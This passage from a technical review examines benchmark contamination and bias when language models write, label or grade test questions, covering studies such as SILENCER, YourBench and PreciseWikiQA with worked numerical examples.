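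The judging model accepted at least one document for 10,672 of 11,266 test questions, or 95%. The true share may be lower, because a question counted even if the model wrongly accepted just one of as many as 100 documents, and its judgements agreed with those of human annotators only 83% of the time. Even so, the result shows how much ordinary decontamination leaves behind, since Kusuma and colleagues describe Pythia's training text as already decontaminated. However, Pythia often failed to recall these facts. Without documents, it gave an exactly matching answer to only 31% of the questions for which the search had found a document.

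This would be the right check for LMExamQA, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-4's training text. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that corpus search in general works only for models whose training data is public.

### Measuring novelty

An evaluator without access to the training text can still measure how different a new benchmark is from existing ones. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, do this for programming problems. They convert the problems into embeddings and estimate two distributions, p for the old benchmark and q for the new one. Novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

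novelty = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ) dx

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if many new problems lie where the old benchmark has few. As a simplified example, suppose 90% of the old problems are about lists and 10% about graphs, while the new benchmark is split evenly. Its novelty is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

The measure could show that a generator has gone back to producing problems like those in a familiar benchmark, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not directly address how to make contamination-free benchmarks. The measure compares the new problems only with the chosen benchmark, and like the average ROUGE-L score, it can hide a few exact copies. A benchmark of factual questions on an unusual subject could also score as highly novel even if every answer is in an encyclopedia.

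Garg and colleagues had GPT-4o write problems and solutions, then discarded the problems whose solutions failed the tests. The final sets were less novel than the unfiltered ones. They attribute this to memorisation, because a model is more likely to fail on problems unlike those in its training text. LMExamQA's instruction that GPT-4 should be able to answer its own questions probably has a similar effect, favouring questions about well-documented facts.

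### Checking the source as well as the questions

Writing test items with a language model is now common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31% included model-generated items. The review concerns construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure.

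The reviewers recommend checking test items for contamination when a benchmark is created, especially if a language model wrote them. For any benchmark, they also recommend investigating whether common training datasets contain the source material or similar data. If a test requires background knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

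When a generator works from a source snippet, an evaluator at least has a specific text to date and search for. For LMExamQA, the only source material to check this way is GPT-4's entire training data.

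## When a model is tested on questions it wrote

GPT-4 wrote and graded LMExamQA but was not tested on it. Later studies have measured how much a model gains on its own questions. Two from 2025 found a clear advantage, while three from 2026 found no consistent one. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who decides which answers are correct, a factor that has little to do with pretraining.

### Measuring the advantage

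*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write multiple-choice tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. Each model wrote its questions from a task description and a list of attributes such as topic, with no source text, and also supplied the answer key.

Raw scores on these tests are not comparable, because one generator may write harder questions than another. The researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

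relative performance = accuracy of the model / mean accuracy of the reference models

The bias of model M on a test written by generator G is then:

bias(M, G) = relative performance of M on G's test − relative performance of M on a human-made benchmark

Self-bias is the case where M and G are the same model. Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the group averages 70%, and 60% on the human benchmark, where the group also averages 60%. Its relative performances are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

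The human benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Contamination of the human benchmarks distorts these comparisons. If a model has memorised part of MATH, its relative performance there is inflated, so its measured bias is too low on every generated test and the clean models' biases are too high. Some models did show negative bias on nearly all the generated tests. A statistical check that predicts a model's score on the human benchmark from its scores on synthetic ones flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The check is not fully independent evidence, since it also relies on the gap between generated and human tests.

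The distortion can affect the figures for individual models, but it should cancel out in the mean. The seven models were also the reference group in this experiment, so their relative performances on any test average exactly 1, whether or not some of them have memorised it. Mean self-bias is therefore the generators' average relative performance on their own tests, minus 1. In mathematics, a generator typically scored about 10% above the group's average on its own test.

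### Labels, domain and style

Yuan and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one feature of the human benchmark at a time:

- For language style, the model rewords the human questions, and the human answer key stays the same.
- For question domain, the model writes the questions, but a human rewords them and supplies the key.
- For wrong labels, the human questions stay the same, and the model supplies the key.

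Each part of the bias is the model's relative performance on the altered test minus its relative performance on the original benchmark.

| Part | Mathematics | Share of the parts' sum | Language understanding | Share of the parts' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |
| Self-bias, measured directly | 0.103 | | 0.058 | |

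The three parts add up to 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language understanding, more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain. They must overlap, so the percentages show the parts' order of importance but not their exact shares. One possible reason for the excess is that the researchers measured the label part on human-written questions, which a model may mislabel more often than its own.

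Wrong labels help a generator because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If it marks B as correct when the answer is C, and chooses B again when it takes the test, it earns a point that a model correctly answering C loses. Let e be the share of wrong labels, r the chance that the generator repeats its error, and s the chance that another model makes the same error. The generator's advantage from these questions is e(r − s). One estimate in the study put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. If r were 0.8 and s were 0.3, the generator would gain 0.12 × 0.5, or 6 percentage points.

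Yuan and colleagues also prove that models do better on average with labels they wrote themselves. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. The models' average accuracy with their own labels exceeds their average accuracy with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group by:

(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

This is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. Suppose one model answers B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, while a second does the reverse. Each agrees with its own label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but with a label from one of the two models chosen at random only 50% of the time. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the advantage would exist even if both answers were wrong.

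The domain figure is less certain than it appears in the table. o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reworded and labelled the questions because hiring people to do so many was impractical. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as a tested model, part of the label bias remains in the domain figure. Two of the seven tested models also came from OpenAI. The estimate that 12% of labels were wrong also depends on o3-mini's judgement.

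### Pooling several generators

*SILENCER* is also the name of a method for reducing self-bias. It uses several generators and has four steps:

1. Each generator lists attributes for the questions, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges the best entries into its own. This should widen the range of questions.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, so that no test has a single model's style.
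3. All the generators answer the reworded question. The original generator reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final label.
4. The method combines the tests into one, taking more questions from the tests that seem less biased.

Measuring self-bias directly for the last step would require a human benchmark, which users of the method usually don't have, so the method uses the combined test as a substitute. It starts by weighting the separate tests equally and calculating each model's score on the combined test. It then correlates each test's scores with the combined scores, gives more weight to tests with higher correlations, and repeats until the weights settle.

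The table shows self-bias after successive steps and, in brackets, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human benchmarks. The starting values differ from the earlier ones because this experiment repeatedly drew different groups of generators and reference models.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
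| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Combined with equal weights | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| Combined with adjusted weights | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler method of generating questions. Across both methods and all three subjects, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlations are an imperfect measure of quality because the study found signs of contamination in two of the human benchmarks.

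Simply combining the tests accounts for between 56% and 74% of the reduction in self-bias. This is mostly dilution, because a model that wrote a third of the questions benefits from self-bias on only that third. With three generators and equal weights, self-bias in mathematics was 0.031, close to a third of the 0.100 that remained after the first three steps. With seven generators, it was 0.008. Adjusting the weights adds little when there are few generators. With three, the weights tracked the true self-bias poorly.

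Label calibration, the third step, did less than the earlier analysis suggested. Used alone, it reduced self-bias by 8% in mathematics and 27% in language understanding, although wrong labels were supposedly the largest cause in both. In mathematics, rewording the questions helped slightly more. The remedy may be weak, because the original generator still makes the final decision. Label accuracy, as judged with o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Still, the experiment does not confirm that wrong labels cause two thirds of the problem.

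### Tests of translation

A text can have many good translations, so translation has no single answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses translation to study Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each direction of translation, following instructions to vary the topic, length and style. All three models translated each text, and the model that wrote it graded the translations from 1 to 6. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have much less text online than English.

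The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. If θ(i, o) is the average rank of model i on the benchmark of model o, then:

bias of model i = θ(i, i) − average of θ(i, o) over the other models o

The table shows the ranks and the resulting biases, averaged over the four languages. A negative bias means a model ranks itself better than the other models rank it. The last column gives the bias when each model only wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, a separate translation-scoring program, graded the results.

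| Translator | Rank by Gemini | Rank by GPT | Rank by Claude | Bias, writing and grading | Bias, writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 | −0.124 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 | −0.239 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 | −0.093 |

Claude's bias, for example, is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Every model ranks first on its own benchmark, so the benchmark someone uses would determine which translation system they choose.

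Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, and all three models did show more bias when they did both than when they only wrote. But when the models only graded translations of texts that people had written, the biases were −0.302 for Gemini, −0.443 for GPT and −0.303 for Claude. For Gemini and GPT, that is more bias than when they did both. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but grading may account for most of the effect.

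The formula also exaggerates self-preference, because each peer's benchmark favours that peer and so lowers the model's rank. If three equally good models have an average rank of 2, and each benchmark improves its own model's rank to 1.5, the other two must drop to an average of 2.25. The formula then gives 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, although each benchmark improved its own model's rank by only 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that peer rankings are only a proxy for quality and recommend checking them against human judgements.

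### Why writing the texts gives an advantage

In the main experiment, each generator wrote a reference translation alongside its text, which seems to have steered it towards texts it could translate. On MetricX, where lower is better, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts scored 2.7 when Gemini also wrote the references and 8.5 when it wrote only the texts. But self-bias persisted without the references. For Bemba, it was −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT and −0.76 for Claude.

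Xu and colleagues suggest that a model writing in a language it knows poorly falls back on a few habitual patterns, which it then handles better than its competitors do. Texts by the same model resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Of the texts in Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's, 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's broke down into repetition. In one Aymara text, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence about mobile phones.

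The evidence that models repair their own broken texts better than other models do is weak. The percentages for Gemini's broken Aymara texts imply that Gemini kept the repetition in 47 of 52 translations, while the other two models each kept it in 49. Repetition also doesn't explain why GPT had the largest bias from writing alone, since GPT produced far fewer broken texts than Gemini.

The evidence that variety matters is stronger. The researchers selected the 50 most varied and the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX as the grader, the varied texts reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude. Filtering the texts cannot remove a grader's preference for its own translations. When the models also graded the translations, Claude's improvement was smaller, from −0.685 to −0.600, and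 GPT's was not statistically significant.

Self-bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a second experiment, which used open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's bias grew from −0.02 with English prompts to −0.39 with Bemba ones. But GPT's was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so a weak command of the language cannot fully explain the bias.

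The size of the gap between the tested models also matters. The same three models all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba. On Chinese-to-English translation, each model still gave itself the highest grade, but the differences were at most 0.09 on the six-point scale.

### Three studies without a clear advantage

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents ATAD, a benchmark in which models look for flaws in short texts, such as a sentence that does not belong in a paragraph. Four models each generated a test of 700 problems, and twelve models took all four tests. The paper's bias index is the average accuracy of models from the generator's family minus that of all other models. The index was −0.5 points for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini, 2.0 for Claude and −0.6 for LLaMA.

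These figures match the published accuracies only without the five lowest-scoring models. With all twelve included, the index is 13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and 4.3 for LLaMA. The larger numbers mostly reflect which families contain weak models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 16% and 25% on all four tests, which lowers the Claude average no matter which model wrote the questions.

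A fairer comparison uses only the four generators and the measure from *SILENCER*. GPT-4o scored 1.000 times the average of the four on its own test, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.984 on its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.003 and LLaMA-3.3-70B 0.982. Mean self-bias is about −0.01, compared with 0.10 in the mathematics experiment. The study's conclusion therefore holds, although its index is a poor measure.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a software version satisfies a requirement. For example, in the package manager Cargo, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1", which means 2.0.0 or later. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each proposed 60 of the 240 questions, and the rest came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' proposed answers and kept a question only if two independent programs agreed on its answer.

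Five of the six tested models did better on questions from their own family than on those from the other two. The differences ranged from about 3 points for the Claude models to 10 for GPT-4.1, but none was statistically significant. The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 14 points lower on its own questions, a statistically significant difference.

A sample of 60 is too small to rule out a moderate advantage. At around 80% accuracy, comparing 60 of a model's own questions with 120 others gives a standard error of about 6 points. A true advantage of 8 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

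The comparison also mixes self-bias with difficulty. If Gemini's questions were the hardest, Gemini would appear to do badly on its own questions and the other two families would appear to do well on theirs. Averaging the differences over the three families cancels this effect if each question set is about equally hard for every model. The average differences are 2.9 points for Claude, 7.7 for GPT and −13.9 for Gemini, which leaves a self-bias of about −1 point, with a margin of error of several points. The results are therefore consistent with Gemini having written harder questions and no family having an advantage on its own.

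The remaining study differs more in its design. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini write questions meant to reveal social bias, such as one in which a founder, either male or female, asks for help negotiating company shares. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers and repeatedly revised the questions to draw more biased answers from five target models. The researchers then tested nine other models and found no significant difference between those related to a target model and the rest.

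This is weak evidence about self-bias as the other studies define it. GPT-5-mini wrote all the questions, so the "generator families" in the comparison appear to be the families of the target models. The questions also have no correct answers, so a model cannot benefit from sharing the generator's knowledge or its labelling errors.

### Why the results differ

The source of the labels explains much of the difference between *SILENCER* and SemVerBench. In *SILENCER*, the generator wrote the answer key, and its errors were apparently the largest source of bias. In SemVerBench, software supplied the answers, so only question domain and language style could favour a generator. If those effects were as large as in *SILENCER*'s mathematics tests, they would add 0.045 to relative performance, or about 3.6 points for models that average 80%. A design like SemVerBench's would need roughly 1,450 of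 a model's own questions, instead of 60, to detect a difference that small with 80% power.

ATAD had enough problems to reveal a 10% advantage, and the generator wrote the labels, but the selection rule puts the generator at a disadvantage. The same model also plays the student, who tries to solve each problem. Problems the student fails go into the benchmark, and problems it solves go back to be made harder. If the student repeats an error in the answer key, it counts as having solved the problem, so the problem goes back. The rule therefore tends to remove the questions on which the generator would benefit from its own mistakes. Some solved problems still stay in when attempts to make them harder run out, and GPT-4o still solved 72% of its own final problems. The near-zero result could mean that there was no self-bias, or that the selection rule cancelled it.

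Labels cannot explain the translation results, because bias appeared there even with an outside grader and no answer key. Language seems to matter most in those results, since bias from writing alone nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English. All three studies without a clear advantage used English questions, apart from the version notation in SemVerBench. No study has varied the task, label source, language and sample size separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

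### How self-bias relates to leakage

Self-bias is the advantage a model has over other models on questions it wrote, while leakage occurs when models answer from pretraining knowledge instead of the source text. A test can have either problem without the other. For example, if every model already knows who invented the Fresnel lens, a question about it gives no advantage to the model that wrote it, but it still doesn't test reading. Comparing a model's score with the group's average doesn't reveal this kind of leakage, because leakage raises both.

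The two can also combine, as in the earlier example of 100 facts. The generator scored 100% on questions about the 70 facts it knew, and the other two models scored 79% and 64%, so its relative performance was 1.23. On a fair test of all 100 facts, the three would score 70%, 60% and 60%, and the generator's relative performance would be 1.11. The difference, about 0.13, is its self-bias, which comes entirely from differences in stored knowledge. If all three models knew the same 70 facts, self-bias would be zero, even though every model could answer every question from memory.

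Differences in training text would mainly appear in the domain part of self-bias, but that part has other possible causes. A generator might write many algebra questions because it has seen many, or because it is good at algebra. *SILENCER* does not separate these explanations. Its domain figures, 0.025 and 0.008, suggest that leakage contributes little to self-bias in those tests, but they do not measure how much leakage the models share.

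Combining tests from several generators reduces the proportion of questions about facts that only any one generator knows. Like LMExamQA's peer examination, it doesn't address the knowledge that the generators have in common.

Repeated labelling errors are a separate fault, and they can occur even when no model has seen the source. Suppose a generator reads the invented passage about Carrow Point, asks when the keeper moved the light, and wrongly records the answer as 1874, the year the lighthouse opened. When it takes the test, it may misread the passage in the same way and be marked correct, while a model that gives the right answer, 1931, is marked wrong. The error is at least easy to find, because a person or another model can check the label against the passage.

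## YourBench: questions written from passages of a source document

YourBench is a free software tool that turns a collection of documents into a benchmark. A language model writes each question from a short passage and quotes the words that support its answer, so that a program or a person can check the quote against the passage. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) describe the tool and test its questions in *YourBench*. Most of these researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

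### Why a passage should help

GPT-4 wrote the LMExamQA questions from memory, so the test covered only what GPT-4 knew. A source passage supplies the topic and the answer from outside the generator. Let S be the facts in the source documents and, as before, T the facts that the tested model knows. If the generator chooses evenly from S, a model that answers without the documents can expect this score:

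expected score = |S ∩ T| / |S|

The generator's own knowledge no longer appears in the formula. In the earlier example of 100 facts, two models that had each learned 60 of them scored 79% and 64% on the generator's test. If a document stated all 100 facts and the generator wrote a question on each, both models would score 60%. This removes the unfair difference between them but not the leakage, since each model can still answer 60% of the questions without reading the document. Part of the difference would return if the generator wrote more questions about facts it had already learned, or added facts that weren't in the document.

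Majurski and Matuszek (2025) argue in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* that a model can turn a paragraph into a question more reliably than it can answer that question from memory, so it can write questions that it could not answer without the passage. They had 13 models write questions from the same passages and found no sign that models did especially well on their own questions. One would expect this if the answers came from the passages, but the comparison used raw scores, which also depend on the difficulty of each model's questions.

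Reviewers can also check the answer key against the source passage. If the questions leak, anyone with the documents can generate new ones from other passages.

### Dividing the document

YourBench first converts web pages, PDFs and Word files into a common text format, using a model to describe any images in words. It then divides each document into passages, called chunks, by computing an embedding for every sentence and comparing each sentence with the next. Once a chunk reaches a minimum length, it ends when the next sentence is too different in meaning or would take the chunk over a maximum length.

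Suppose the three sentences about Carrow Point come from a local history booklet that then describes the birds of the headland. The change of subject lowers the similarity between neighbouring sentences, so YourBench should put the passages about the lighthouse and the birds in different chunks. It also joins randomly chosen chunks of the same document for questions that need facts from several places.

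Current models could read the whole booklet at once, but Shashidhar and colleagues divide documents because models tend to overlook material in long texts. Majurski and Matuszek divide them to spread the questions across the document. A short chunk is also quicker to check than a whole document. Majurski and Matuszek's pipeline uses the document's own sections as chunks. A model lists the topics in each section that an expert should know, then writes one question for each topic, with an answer and an explanation. For a paper on robotic prosthetic hands, it found an average of 7.7 topics per chunk and wrote 210 questions. Without the list of topics, a generator might keep writing questions about the most prominent fact in each section.

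The disadvantage is lost context. For example, a chunk may state that the keeper moved the light in 1931 without naming the lighthouse. YourBench therefore also gives the generator the document's title and a summary of the whole text written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.

### What the prompt asks for

YourBench's prompt describes the chunk as the "sole source text for developing rich, meaningful questions", but doesn't explicitly forbid the generator to use its own knowledge. The generator is also told to consider "underlying theories" and may write hypothetical questions and questions about applications, which can easily go beyond the passage.

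The generator must return each question with an answer, a difficulty estimate, and direct quotations from the chunk that support the answer. It must not use phrases such as "as per the text", so that each question makes sense on its own. YourBench gives the same material to several models and pools their questions.

From the Carrow Point chunk, the generators might produce these three:

- "In which year did the keeper of Carrow Point move the light?" The answer is 1931, with the quotation "In 1931 the keeper, Ada Renwick, moved the light to a lower gallery".
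- "Which city did the lens of Carrow Point lighthouse come from?" The answer is Paris, with the quotation "A Paris workshop supplied its Fresnel lens".
- "Who invented the Fresnel lens?" The answer is Augustin-Jean Fresnel, with the same quotation about the workshop.

### Checking the quotations

Generators sometimes misquote. To catch this, YourBench compares each quotation q with every stretch s of the chunk and keeps the best match:

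match = max over s of 2 × LCS(q, s) / (|q| + |s|)

This is the ROUGE-L formula with characters in place of words. LCS is the length of the longest shared sequence, which may have gaps, and |q| and |s| are the lengths of the two texts. A long chunk does not lower the score, because only its best-matching stretch counts. YourBench averages the score over all of a question's quotations and keeps the question if the average is above 0.85. The researchers chose this threshold by experiment, to remove unsupported questions without losing too many good ones.

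All three Carrow Point quotations match exactly and score 1. If a generator left out the keeper's name and the commas around it, the first quotation would have 53 characters instead of 67 and score 2 × 53 / (53 + 67), or 0.88, which is still a pass. If it wrote 1932 instead of 1931, the score would be 2 × 66 / (67 + 67), or 0.99, although the changed digit is part of the answer. A second version of the formula, in the paper's appendix, counts only the longest unbroken match. Under that version, the shortened quotation would score 0.66 and fail, but the one with the wrong year would still pass. Averaging adds leniency, since two exact quotations and a third that scores 0.6 average 0.87.

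A bigger limitation is that the program never compares the quotation with the answer. The question about Fresnel passes with a perfect score, although the passage does not say who invented the lens. The first question would also pass if the generator recorded 1874 as the answer.

The paper contains real cases of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a question about how many children a woman in a news story had and gave the correct answer, four. As support, it quoted a sentence from the story about her optimism that doesn't mention children. Phi-4-mini quoted a witness at a hearing on childcare rules almost word for word, but human reviewers found that the quote did not support its answer about how his testimony had influenced the debate.

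A matching quotation therefore shows only that certain words, or something very close to them, are in the passage. If those words state the answer, the passage supports it, but the tested model may still be able to answer without the passage. For example, another question in the paper, based on a scholarship application form, asks how applicants will hear about the decision. The quotation is exact and human reviewers accepted the question, but almost anyone could guess that the answer is by email.

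### Merging near-duplicates

When several models write questions from the same chunk, some questions will be nearly identical. YourBench groups questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9, keeps one from each group, and gives it a weight equal to the group's size. If five models each wrote a question about when the keeper moved the light, YourBench would keep one and count it five times.

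The weights are meant to approximate a score on the full set without running every question. They also give more influence to the topics that the generators produce the most questions about. If five models all generated more questions about the Paris lens than about the lower gallery, the lens question would count more, even though a tested model could guess its answer more easily.

This step compares the new questions only with one another, so it would not detect a copy of an MMLU question among them.

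### What human reviewers found

Shashidhar and colleagues also had people judge a sample of 2,000 questions generated by the 26 models in their study. Three of 20 trained annotators rated each question after seeing the chunk, the summary, the answer and its quotations. They rated a question valid if it was clear and sensible, the supplied text alone was enough to answer it, and the quotations supported the answer. When they disagreed, the majority rating was used. On average, about 85% of a model's questions were valid after automatic filtering.

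OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions were the least varied. The researchers suggest that it kept to routine questions about easily identified facts. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid.

The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement as defined by the measure's formula. If 85% of the individual ratings were "valid", an AC1 of 0.71 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of the questions. Two people who marked 85% of the questions valid at random would agree on 74.5%. AC1 is much higher than this small difference suggests because its formula uses a far lower figure for chance agreement. The 85% average may still be about right, but the verdict on any one question is uncertain.

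Majurski and Matuszek found a similar rate when they checked 120 questions that gpt-oss-120b had written from textbooks. The question and answer were correct in 111 cases, and the textbook passage fully supported 104, or 87%. In most of the other 16, the model had added correct information of its own or written a question that referred to the text.

Applied to the lighthouse, the checks would probably have these results:

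| Question | Quotation check | Human review | Answerable without the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the keeper move the light? | Pass | Valid | Almost certainly not |
| Which city did the lens come from? | Pass | Valid | Possibly, by guessing |
| Who invented the Fresnel lens? | Pass | Invalid | Yes |

Human review removes the worst question but does not distinguish between the other two. The annotators judged whether the passage was enough to answer a question, but not whether it was necessary. YourBench does not include the closed-book check needed to test that.

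### TEMPORA-0325

The 2,000 reviewed questions came from TEMPORA-0325, a collection of 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025. It includes government, corporate, legal and medical documents, as well as news, sports reports and blogs. The main experiments used a subset that covered eight types of source equally.

Shashidhar and colleagues built the document collection to distinguish what a model reads in a supplied document from what it remembers. The documents were too new for the models in the study to have memorised them. A generator that writes a correct question and answer about a new event must therefore have used the document. A tested model has to use it too, and an answer from memory may be out of date.

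A recent document can still report older facts. One of the paper's examples, a text about companies' cybersecurity spending, describes a survey from May to July 2024. A model could have learned the survey's results from earlier reports.

The protection is also temporary. The researchers published the documents in April 2025, along with more than 150,000 questions and answers based on them, so models with later training cutoffs may have trained on both.

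### Tests that should draw on memory

In another experiment, Shashidhar and colleagues used Wikipedia, which is probably in every large model's training text. They recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total. They tested eight models on both versions, and the models ranked in the same order by average score. The new questions were harder on average, though not in every subject. The best model scored 91% on the original social science questions and 52% on the new ones, but in virology it scored 56% on the original questions and 65% on the new ones.

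The identical order is weaker evidence than it seems. The second, third and fourth models were within 0.6 points of one another on the new questions, going by the scores for each subject. The averages printed in the paper give a slightly different order, but some of those averages do not match the paper's subject scores. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30.

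The experiment also cannot show that the new questions are free of leakage. MMLU tests factual knowledge, so a model that has learned more from Wikipedia should do better on both versions. The new questions remove only the advantage a model gets from having memorised MMLU itself.

*HalluLens* is a set of tests for hallucination, which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define as output inconsistent with a model's training text or with the text it has received. One of the tests, PreciseWikiQA, consists of short factual questions with no accompanying passage. They chose Wikipedia because models have trained on it. If the answers were not in the training text, a failure might only mean that the model never had the information.

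The pipeline works as follows:

1. It sorts 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, which is high for pages that are only a few links away from most others. This is a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training text.
2. It draws 500 pages from each group and picks one section of each page at random, which gives 5,000 passages.
3. A model writes a question that the section alone should be enough to answer.
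4. In a separate step, a model answers the question from the section. If the section does not contain the answer, the pipeline tries another question. It also discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

The separate answering step can reject a question like the one about Fresnel, which passes YourBench's quotation check. It can still miss such questions, because the answering model may also draw on its memory. When Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the reference answers, 97.2% were correct.

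GPT-4o answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, the most of the 13 models tested. Llama 3.1 405B answered only 31.6% correctly, largely because it declined to answer 57% of them. As with Pythia and the TriviaQA questions, a fact's presence in the training text did not mean that a model could recall it.

Even if every label were correct and fully supported, the same questions would, like SQuAD, make a poor reading test if presented with their passages. This is because GPT-4o could answer more than half of them without the passage.

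### New questions for every run

PreciseWikiQA generates 5,000 new questions for each evaluation, so publishing an old set does little harm. The pipeline takes the same number of pages from each difficulty group because scores would vary if some sets were harder than others. Over three runs, the average standard deviation was below 1.01%. For a model that correctly answers half of 5,000 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the sets seem to be about equally difficult.

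New LMExamQA questions would still come from GPT-4's memory, but new PreciseWikiQA questions can come from different pages and sections, even if the generator stays the same. Regeneration removes the advantage of having seen the earlier questions, but the tested models still benefit from having seen the source. GPT-4o's steady score means that it can answer about the same share of each new set from memory.

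The effect of changing the question generator is harder to control than the effect of changing the passages. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote long multiple-choice questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with scores on human-written questions about the same passages, compared with 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick's questions.

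*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) uses the PreciseWikiQA procedure to test diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them one at a time. But it replaces Llama with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the question writer and the judge of the answers. Its scores can be compared with each other but not with those that Bang and colleagues reported, because both the questions and the marking may be easier or harder. To compare models over several years, evaluators would need to keep the same generator and judge as well as the same documents. Models with public weights are the safest choice for both roles, since a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time.

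## Why a model told to use only the snippet may not do so

YourBench's prompt describes the chunk as the sole source text but doesn't forbid the generator from using its own knowledge. Forbidding this should reduce the number of questions that draw on outside knowledge, but it cannot guarantee that there are none.

### How an instruction acts on a model

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token from its weights and the text so far:

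P(next token) = f(weights, text so far)

An instruction is part of the model's input, so it can greatly change the probabilities of what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the weights or whatever they store about lighthouses. Suppose that without the instruction, a generator would go beyond the Carrow Point snippet in 30% of its questions. The instruction might reduce this to 2%, but nothing in the calculation sets it to zero.

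The model also needs its stored knowledge to understand the snippet, which doesn't explain that a lighthouse keeper is a person or that a gallery is part of a tower. The same weights supply these meanings and the name of the lens's inventor. Researchers have looked for parts of the network that handle only stored knowledge or only context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews work on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. One study found that some heads promote information from the context and others promote memorised knowledge. Later work found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

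Models follow instructions because developers reward them for it in post-training, and the effect can be large. As Kutomanov (2026) recounts in *Instruction Capacity*, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained on human demonstrations and ratings, to those of a GPT-3 model with a hundred times as many weights. But such training raises the average reward over many examples, so it makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It may also work less well for the instruction to use only the snippet, because a rater sees the finished question but not where its content came from, and a correct extra fact can look helpful.

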